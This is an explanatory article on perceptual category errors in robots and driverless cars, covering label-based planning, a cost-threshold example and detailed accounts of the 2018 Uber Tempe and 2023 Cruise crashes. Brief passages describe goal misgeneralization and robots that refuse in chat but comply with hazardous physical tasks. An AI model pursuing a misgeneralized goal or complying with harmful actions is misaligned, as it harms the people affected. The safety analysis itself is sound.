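# Perceptual category errors: how machines with the right goal come to harm people and animals

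## How a wrong label leads a machine with the right goal to do harm

A perceptual category error happens when a machine pursues the goal its makers intended but puts a person, animal or event it senses into the wrong category and acts on that mistake. The machines that can fail in this way are embodied agents, which sense the physical world and act in it. They include robots, driverless cars and automated weapons. For example, a robot may be lifting boxes, as the factory intended, and take hold of a worker because its software has labelled the worker a box.

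*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system. According to the paper, the perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and this error carried over into the software that plans the car's motion. Even a car with the right goal, avoiding obstacles, will drive into an obstacle that it has labelled as sky.

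### From sensor to motor

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design of a driverless car as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Detection software picks out what seem to be separate objects in the data, and a classifier gives each one a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Tracking links successive detections of the same object so the system can estimate its speed and path. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a safe trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe a similar sequence for robots in general and warn that errors grow along it, so if the classifier mislabels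 an object, the reasoning, the plan and the action can all go wrong in turn.

A wrong label can cause a wrong forecast because some forecasting software uses different rules of motion for different labels. A pedestrian can step in any direction, but a car cannot slide sideways. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, note that a motion model made for vehicles is too restrictive for people. If such a forecaster receives the label "car" for someone standing at the kerb, it cannot predict a quick sidestep into the road. In their example of the reverse error, the forecaster Trajectron++ received the label "pedestrian" for a car. Its predictions spread out sharply, which can make the driverless car using them change its own plan without warning.

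Ivanovic and colleagues examined the Lyft Level 5 dataset, 1,118 hours of driving data from Palo Alto, and found that the most likely label changed during observation for 2.1% of road users. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a definite label, but about 14,500 road users went from one definite label to another. One was a pedestrian waiting to cross the street, right beside the vehicle collecting the data, whom the software labelled a car. Distance therefore doesn't fully explain the switches. Momentary flicker doesn't fully explain them either, since taking the majority label over half a second corrected only 1–3% of them.

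Later modules have little information with which to correct a perception error. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on training perception and prediction together, says that the connections between modules often carry only a few selected quantities, such as position, velocity and distance. It adds that existing modular designs have shown no practical way to stop errors from accumulating across stages while still running in real time. Advocates of modular designs argue that they make it easier for engineers to trace a failure to the module that produced the error.

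Some newer cars use end-to-end systems, in which engineers train the whole path from sensor input to steering and acceleration jointly, and no module has to pass the label "pedestrian" to another. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's move to this design to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Such systems may still mislabel people, because much of the older structure remains. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that these systems count as end-to-end because their learned parts are coupled around the final driving behaviour, and that they keep plenty of internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned numerical representations between its components and also produces explicit objects and semantic attributes, which the company uses for safety checks while the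 car drives.

Even a network with no readable labels can respond to a person as it would to empty road, and for that person this is still a category error. The error is harder to find afterwards because, as Ivanovic and colleagues observe, end-to-end methods account for class probabilities only implicitly, which makes them difficult to probe. Partly for this reason, McAllister and colleagues recommended that designers also train such networks to produce human-readable intermediate outputs.

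### Something to act on, or something to disregard

Many embodied agents are built to act on a target category, such as boxes to lift, missiles to shoot down or tissue to cut. If an agent's perception misclassifies a person or animal as a target, the agent does to them what it was built to do to targets. Skill makes this error more dangerous, because a weapon that aims well is more likely to hit a friendly aircraft it has labelled a missile.

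A wrong label can also do harm by causing a machine to ignore something it should avoid. A driverless car can safely ignore much of what its sensors register, such as shadows or blowing paper. If it labels a person as something it can ignore, or detects only clear road where the person is, it won't brake or swerve. The trailer that the software mistook for sky is an example.

The two routes require different kinds of caution. When a label is uncertain, a lifting robot can hold still, which is usually safe, but a car is already moving and does harm by continuing as before, so its software must trigger an action to prevent the harm.

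Current robot agents have trouble holding still when they lack grounds to act. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether agents abstain in such cases and sorts their failures into clusters. In 702 cases, the agent settled on a specific object with unwarranted certainty and planned as though it had confirmed the object by sight. In another 430, it invented a target, in one instance a red card that was not in the scene. These failures show agents committing to a target on evidence that does not support it, which is the step that matters when a person or animal is mislabeled as the target. The paper's examples involve blocks and cards, however, so the counts do not measure how often a robot would seize a person.

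### Three ways to get the category wrong

Sometimes a perception system applies the wrong label even though the right one is available. For example, the software labeled the pedestrian in the Lyft data "car", although "pedestrian" was on its list. Better sensors or more training data can in principle fix this kind of error.

Sometimes a classifier has no suitable label for an object. The Lyft dataset uses four classes: bicycle, car, pedestrian and unknown. A dog in the road can only be labelled "unknown" or mislabelled as one of the other three, and even a more accurate classifier could not label it a dog. What happens to the dog depends on how the designers decided to treat unknowns, which make up 71.8% of the road users in that dataset.

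A machine can also identify every object correctly but misclassify what is happening. McAllister and colleagues imagine a driverless car approaching an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception software correctly labels the oncoming car as a car, but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. The software therefore classifies the event as "driving straight on", and the system has no reason to predict a turn. The resulting crash is as bad as if the software had missed the car altogether.

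Many perceptual mistakes are not category errors. *StopWatch* (2026) studies simulated robots that must find a named kind of object and stop near it. Wrong judgements about whether the object was in view caused 43% of its system's failures, and wrong estimates of the object's distance caused another 26%. A robot that knocks someone over because it overestimated their distance by two metres has made a perceptual error, but it correctly classified them as a person.

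### What the likeliest label leaves out

A classifier usually assigns a probability to every label in its set. The next module receives only the most probable label, so the probabilities are lost.

Suppose a car's perception reports the following about something ahead: "other" 0.5, "vehicle" 0.3, "person" 0.2. The car can stop or carry on. Let hitting a person cost 10,000 and a needless stop cost 1, in whatever unit one likes. To keep the sum short, suppose that stopping for a real person costs nothing, and that only hitting a person does any harm. (Hitting a vehicle does harm too, of course, which would only strengthen the case for stopping.)

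Write p for the probability that the thing is a person. Carrying on costs 10,000 with probability p, so its expected cost is p × 10,000. Stopping costs 1 if nobody was there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. The car should stop if

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 1

Collecting the terms in p gives 10,001 × p > 1, so the car should stop whenever p is above 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. In the example, p is 0.2, so the expected loss is 2,000 for carrying on and 0.8 for stopping. The car should clearly stop, even though "person" is the least likely of the three labels.

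In general, if a needless stop carries a penalty c and hitting a person carries a penalty H, the threshold is c / (c + H), which depends only on the ratio of the two. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* develops the general theory for decisions in which different mistakes carry different penalties, including which tables of penalties make sense.

In the arrangement that Ivanovic and colleagues describe as typical, the perception system passes only the most likely label to the planner. If that label is "other" and the planner's rule for "other" is to carry on, the machine carries on. The table shows four scenes in which "other" is the most likely label.

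| Probability of "person" | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of stopping | Cheaper choice | Choice on the label "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.8 | stop | carry on |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | stop | carry on |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.999 | stop | carry on |
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | carry on | carry on |

The planner receives the same label, "other", for all four scenes. Even a more careful planner couldn't tell them apart, so it could only be cautious by stopping for every "other". The car would keep driving even with "person" at a probability of 0.49 and "other" at 0.51. That would be the right choice only if hitting a person were barely worse than stopping unnecessarily. A system that acts on the most likely label therefore behaves as if the two errors were almost equally bad, though no engineer would specify that.

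One fair complaint about the example is that its penalty of 1 for a needless stop is too low. A car that brakes for every one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting a person might hardly move, and hard braking risks a collision from behind. A higher penalty does raise the threshold for braking. But for the car to be right to carry on at p = 0.2, the penalty for a needless stop would have to be more than 2,500, a quarter of the penalty for hitting a person.

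The other, more serious complaint is that the arithmetic depends on the 0.2 being accurate, and real classifiers are often far too confident. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the probabilities in the Lyft data were nearly always close to 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, even for road users whose label later changed. A threshold of 0.0001 doesn't help if the classifier gives "person" a probability of 0 when a person is there. The planner then has no information pointing to a person, and the fault lies in perception.

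McAllister and colleagues argued that each module should report its uncertainty as probabilities, which the next module should be able to take as input. According to Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, most autonomous vehicles still do not capture this uncertainty. They tested its value in a driving simulator by running the same planner with each of two nearly identical forecasters, Trajectron++ and its successor HAICU, which takes class probabilities as input where Trajectron++ does not. Forecasting eight seconds ahead, the car scored 0.79 on the simulator's overall measure of driving with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. At three seconds, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64 respectively.

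This result is encouraging but less direct than it looks, because the simulator supplied no class probabilities. HAICU's advantage therefore came from training on uncertain labels, not from uncertainty about particular objects during the simulation. A simple forecaster that assumed constant velocity also scored 0.72 at eight seconds, well ahead of Trajectron++, so part of the gap is probably due to Trajectron++'s poor long-range forecasts.

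### Wrong goals and lost skills

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It arises under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the failure in simple video games and gives a formal test for it. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little of the intended reward, but its path is more probable if it is optimizing some reward than if it is optimizing nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, which distinguishes it from failures caused by a flawed specification.

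A capability failure occurs when an agent's skills, including its perception, break down in a new situation. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a game-playing agent whose observations they corrupted by changing the image's contrast.

A perceptual category error can look like competent behaviour from outside, even though perception is a skill and an error in it would seem to be a capability failure. A robot that grips a worker firmly and sets him down on the conveyor belt appears to be acting purposefully and well. Read literally, the formal test for goal misgeneralization would count this case, because the test considers only behaviour and cannot distinguish a robot whose goal is to lift people from one whose goal is to lift boxes but which has mislabelled a person.

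It matters whether a failure comes from limited capability or a wrong goal, because a fix for the first can make the second worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. Improving the model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent has learned the wrong goal, the improvement can do damage by making the agent better at pursuing that goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice. Langosco and colleagues say this is especially difficult in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Engineers usually train object classifiers this way, so the distinction is least clear in the component where category errors begin.

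Recent work on robots does not settle how to classify the category error. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave language models control of a robot and read the transcripts of hazardous tasks. They distinguish perceptual uncertainty (the model is unsure what an object is and bases its decision on that doubt), perception failure (it misidentifies the object and never recognizes the hazard), reasoning failure (it identifies the object but does not work out the consequences) and alignment failure (it understands the object and the action but does not judge the action wrong). Perception failure was the most common. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, divide the risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors, and give perceptual error no category of its own. They treat alignment as a question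 of whether a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could. A robot that mistakes a worker for a box does not fit this distinction well, because it can lift boxes and everyone agrees about what it should do with them.

### Is the label part of the goal?

There is a good argument that a wrong label is a case of the wrong goal. In the worked example, the perception system reported a one-in-five chance of a person. The car carried on because somebody had decided to pass on only the most likely label, or had never considered doing otherwise. Somebody also decides how much a needless stop should count against an injury, and whether "dog" goes on the list of labels. These are decisions about what to protect and how much to give up to protect it, and it is hard to say what a goal is without them. On this view, the makers meant "reach the destination without hurting anyone" but built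 "reach the destination without hitting anything whose most likely label is on the list".

The same car would have braked if it had been given the label "person". If a true description of the scene is enough to remove the harmful behaviour, the goal seems to have been sound, because an agent with a wrong goal would still do harm even with a true description.

The reply is strongest when the classifier was confidently wrong, and the objection when the system had registered doubt but the design discarded it. An accident may fit either description, or partly fit both. To tell which applies, investigators need to know whether the sensors registered the body, what labels the software had to choose from, whether any module gave "person" a substantial probability before the label replaced it, and what the machine would have done with the correct label. They also need to know who decided how much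 weight to give false alarms, and why they chose that weight.

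## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian the car never labelled as one

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the crash as the first to kill a pedestrian and involve an autonomous vehicle.

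The car recorded its labels and forecasts, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, could trace the error from the sensors to the brakes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the second-by-second record, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the analysis.

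### The last six seconds

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then forecast the object's path and checked whether that path crossed the car's own.

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was walking east from the median, crossing from the car's left to its right. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

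| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none | no |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | static | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and moving along the left lane | no |
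| 2.6 | bicycle | static | no |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | other | static | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane | fully |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane | fully |

The sensors worked, and the car logged no sensor or system fault during the trip. But the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, although that was one of the labels it could assign.

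Most of the labels the car did use, such as bicycle and vehicle, were for things it should brake for when they are in its way, just as it should for a person. The wrong labels contributed to the crash by leading to wrong forecasts of Herzberg's path. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed her outside the car's lane, either standing still or travelling along the lane beside it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, classified it as static, and planned to steer around it to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path, the planned swerve was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

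### Why the software lost her path

Uber's software tracked each object's positions over time, but whenever it changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. In effect, it treated the object as new, with one known position and no known speed. That is why the forecast went back to "static" at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, and repeatedly in between.

The lost positions would have shown Herzberg walking steadily across the road. She was in the left-turn lanes 5.6 seconds before impact, had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. Given the lane widths in the NTSB's final report, she was moving at about 6 feet per second.

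The label also determined what the NTSB calls an object's goal, which is how the software expected that kind of object to move. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. So when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, as "vehicle" did at 3.9 seconds before impact and "bicycle" at 2.5, the software forecast that Herzberg would go up the road, although she was crossing it. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as static and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

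Even if the software had correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that she would cross, as long as it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers", which slightly overstates the problem, since the car could have reacted to a jaywalker it labelled correctly and consistently.

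The NTSB's account of why the software mislabelled Herzberg is confusing. In both reports, the agency writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That would make the wrong label a result of the design. But in the design as the agency describes it, crosswalks affect the goal the software assigns to an object and have no stated effect on its label. In the final report's analysis, the agency also acknowledges that the software could identify pedestrians, and attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It seems more likely that there were two separate faults: the classifier mislabelled her, for reasons the NTSB did not establish, and the forecaster had no goal to assign to someone crossing there.

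The bicycle may have led the system to misclassify her, since a woman walking beside one has an outline somewhat like a cyclist's. The published timeline gives only the label the system was using at each moment, so it doesn't show whether "pedestrian" was ever close to being chosen.

### A second without braking

The car did not brake hard when it detected the emergency. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which braking changes, so a low limit on it makes the brakes come on gently.

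In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake, up to those limits. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

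Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a nonexistent hazard and the car made a violent manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the agency does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking. Macrae also cites a press report that frequent braking and swerving had given one operator a mild concussion in late 2017.

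Other press reports that Macrae collected suggest that Uber removed the software's emergency braking to make rides more comfortable. Uber reportedly adopted a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in November 2017 and removed the braking a few days later. The two explanations are compatible, because a false alarm is both dangerous and unpleasant for a passenger. The NTSB reports mention only the false alarms.

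When the software registered the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It travelled nearly 19 of those metres during the one second of action suppression. Removing action suppression alone would not have made the car brake hard. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the rule against braking merely to lessen a crash would have applied a second earlier. Removing only that rule would have allowed hard braking for the last 0.2 seconds, which is too short to matter.

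With both rules gone, the car could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but under the jerk limit the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. If the jerk limit had been 20 m/s³, the figure Uber later adopted, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, a speed a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The three settings did most of their harm in combination, so someone reviewing them one at a time could have judged each fairly harmless.

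The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, a car doing 43 mph stops in about 21 metres, and the Volvo had 22. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably have needed slightly more room than it had. But Herzberg was also moving, and Macrae reports a police calculation that she needed only 2.1 more feet to get clear.

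The car also had Volvo's factory-installed City Safety system, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. The system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted Uber's reason, which was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the later reports, Uber and Volvo said the system was switched off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brake module had no way of choosing between commands from two systems.

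Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. City Safety's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about as fast as the car was travelling. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

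Uber's software registered the emergency very late. In simulations, Volvo's system started braking only 0.2 seconds before that point, but it avoided most of the collisions by braking hard at once.

### The operator and the company

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The statement does not mention perception. The phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

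Behind the operator's lapse the agency saw a failing of the company. Its list of contributing factors includes Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". (It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light supervision of testing.)

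The evidence points to a poor safety culture at Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

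The agency noted that Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, but its software assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing mid-block.

The courts also dealt with the operator, not the company. As *What's my role?* (2024) recounts, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years' supervised probation.

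None of this settles whether perception was at fault. The NTSB does not assign blame or liability. An attentive driver could have made up for almost any fault in the software, so finding that the driver was inattentive does little to identify which faults the software had.

### The repairs and Uber's re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its engineers had changed most of the steps described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. The engineers had removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. They had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and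 emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. This is only partly reassuring, because by then the cars were driving a single short loop at up to 25 mph, while Uber's earlier worry about false alarms concerned cars driving through a city at up to 45 mph.

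When the NTSB asked what difference the repairs would have made in Tempe, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company, the new version detected Herzberg and labelled her correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It forecast that she would cross into the car's path, began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and prevented the crash.

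In this test, Uber was checking its own repairs against the one accident they most needed to prevent. Macrae cites press reports that simulation had been only a peripheral part of Uber's development work before the crash, so there was probably little earlier testing of this kind to compare it with.

The test also changed too much at once to show which repair mattered. The new version labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation does not show whether keeping the history would have corrected the forecast while the labels were still wrong. It also included the goal of crossing in mid-block, so we can't tell whether the old planner would have stopped for a correct label. A perfect-perception test would show this by giving an agent a correct description of the scene, leaving everything else as it was, and checking whether the harmful behaviour disappears. Uber's simulation comes close to such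 a test, but it changed the planner along with the labels.

### Wrong labels and accepted risks

The NTSB's timeline shows that the software mislabelled Herzberg, so it does not fully support some early coverage, which suggested that perception had worked. Meyer (2018) relayed a report from the news site The Information that the car had detected Herzberg but that its software had decided it "didn't need to react right away", because Uber had tuned it to ignore many of the objects in its path. The report had some basis, since the software did have a rule for disregarding any object labelled "other" that was not directly in the car's path.

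A more common reading now is that several things failed in sequence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, describes the crash as a breakdown from perception through to action, made worse by weak oversight. This reading seems right, and the record is detailed enough to separate the car's wrong labels from the decisions people at Uber had made in advance.

If the old software had steadily labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from about 4.5 seconds before impact, with nothing else changed, it could have forecast her path from her observed speed, according to the NTSB's description of the rules. That path crossed the car's. With 4 seconds to go, the car could have stopped short of her by braking at about 2.6 m/s², well under half the limit. It would never have reached the state that Uber defined as an emergency, so action suppression would have played no part. Nobody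 has reported running this test, but under the written rules the crash probably would not have happened, and to that extent perception was at fault.

The wrong labels were necessary for her death, but so were several other things. Even with the same wrong labels, Volvo's emergency braking or an attentive driver would probably have saved her. She might well have survived too if the system had kept her earlier positions, since they showed her walking steadily towards the car's lane.

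Only some of those other things were choices about risk. Macrae classes the lost tracking history as "hazard masking", in which a technical feature inadvertently hides a danger. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone at Uber had weighed that danger and accepted it, and it looks like an ordinary engineering mistake in the software between perception and planning. He classes the design that withheld braking when a crash was unavoidable as a "capability constraint", in which designers limit a safety function to benefit another aspect of performance. The one-second delay falls under "sensitivity smoothing", in which they damp a system's responses so that it behaves more smoothly. These two were deliberate. Uber knew that its software raised false alarms and chose to have fewer of them, even though this meant responding late to real ones. The missing goal for jaywalkers is harder to place.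 Macrae counts it as hazard masking too, but Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, so it must have known about them.

The deliberate choices are the best evidence in this case that the goal itself was wrong. Somebody at Uber decided how to weigh a needless stop against a late one, the ratio that sets the cost threshold in the previous section, and arguably decided badly. In Uber's defence, the company expected the operator to brake in an emergency, so it believed it could hold the software back without putting pedestrians at much greater risk. On that reading, Uber's goal was sound, and its mistake was to rely on the attention of an operator whom it seldom checked and did not alert. The NTSB similarly accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected that Uber had removed the other layers of protection that would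 have made this safe.

The software also had a milder option than emergency braking, which was to slow down slightly during the four seconds when it detected something in the roadway ahead but could not settle on a label for it. This response would be class-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on what the object is. A car that slowed for every doubtful object would be annoying to ride in, but perhaps tolerable, since label changes were rare in the Lyft data and most of the road users affected would not have been near the car's path. Herzberg needed another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, which would have taken her about 0.4 seconds at her walking pace. If the car had been travelling 5 mph slower over those last four seconds, it would have reached her about half a second later.

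## The Cruise crash of 2023: a person under the car read as a side impact

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had designed its cars' software to treat anything in the way as a possible pedestrian if it couldn't reliably identify it. On October 2, 2023, one of these cars hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped on top of her, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

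Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator after redacting parts of Exponent's analysis. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) takes this as a sign of functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises because a system working as designed is not good enough for the situation.

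### From a correct label to a lost track

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

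The table combines Exponent's measurements with a merged timeline that Koopman drew up from them. Zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | software labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her | slowing for the red light |
| −4.8 | forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | about 15 mph |
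| −2.9 | Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | software loses her track; labels and tracking are intermittent from here | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | last correct label | about 19 mph |
| −0.25 | software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | left front wheel runs over her | braking |
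| 1.78 | car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | car starts to pull over | rises to as much as 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | car comes to rest | 0 |

Cruise's software correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, whereas Uber's software in Tempe never gave Elaine Herzberg that label. Cruise's software lost both the label and the track once the Nissan had hit the woman and she was tumbling over it. The cause was probably distribution shift, since training data from ordinary traffic includes few people in that position.

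The class-agnostic response then partly worked. The software had no reliable label for what lay ahead, but it detected "occupied space" there and commanded hard braking. The command came only a quarter of a second before impact, so the car had slowed by just 0.5 mph when it hit, but it stopped less than two seconds later. If it had stayed there, the case would have been much less serious.

### Why the car moved again

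After a crash, a separate part of Cruise's software, the collision detection system, classified the collision and selected a response based on what kind of object the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and how severe the impact was.

The system sorted objects by kind into only two categories, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable road users, meaning people who are not inside a vehicle. The second category also included everything else, even objects the software could not classify, so the woman was in the right category whether her label at that moment was "pedestrian" or "unknown".

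The system classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian first. It worked out where an impact had happened from the object's tracked position just beforehand. By then she was so low and close to the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car.

Because the car classified the crash as a side impact, it made an "outermost lane stop", which meant driving to the outermost lane and stopping there. If it had classified the crash as a frontal impact with a vulnerable road user, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

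Even that response should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, the car would probably have stayed still if either the classification or the map had been correct. Cruise wrote in a statement that Exponent's findings agreed with its own internal analysis.

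### Whether the lost label mattered

Exponent concludes that the intermittent labelling of the pedestrian did not contribute to the car's movement after the crash. Under the two-category rule, the software at that stage treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian, so a steadier label would have led to the same response.

This is a clear example of event misclassification. The software correctly classified the person as a pedestrian but misclassified the collision as a side impact. A better pedestrian classifier alone would not have fixed this, because the response depended on where she was.

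The label may still have contributed indirectly to the dragging. Exponent says that intermittent classification and tracking in the last seconds before impact left the car with an unknown object that it did not track accurately. That inaccurate track led to the side-impact classification. In Uber's software, each change of label discarded the object's tracking history. If Cruise's tracker also depended on labels, the changing label helped cause the dragging. The redacted analysis that Cruise released does not show whether the tracker worked this way. The label and the track may instead both have failed because the software had trouble following a tumbling body that then dropped out of the lidars' view.

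Under the class-agnostic rule, the car could not drive off merely because it had failed to recognise a person. But whether it stayed or moved still depended on how the software classified the point of impact, which it had to do at the moment of contact, when its sensors had the worst view. If the rule had been to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car would not have needed to recognise the woman as a person or work out where she was.

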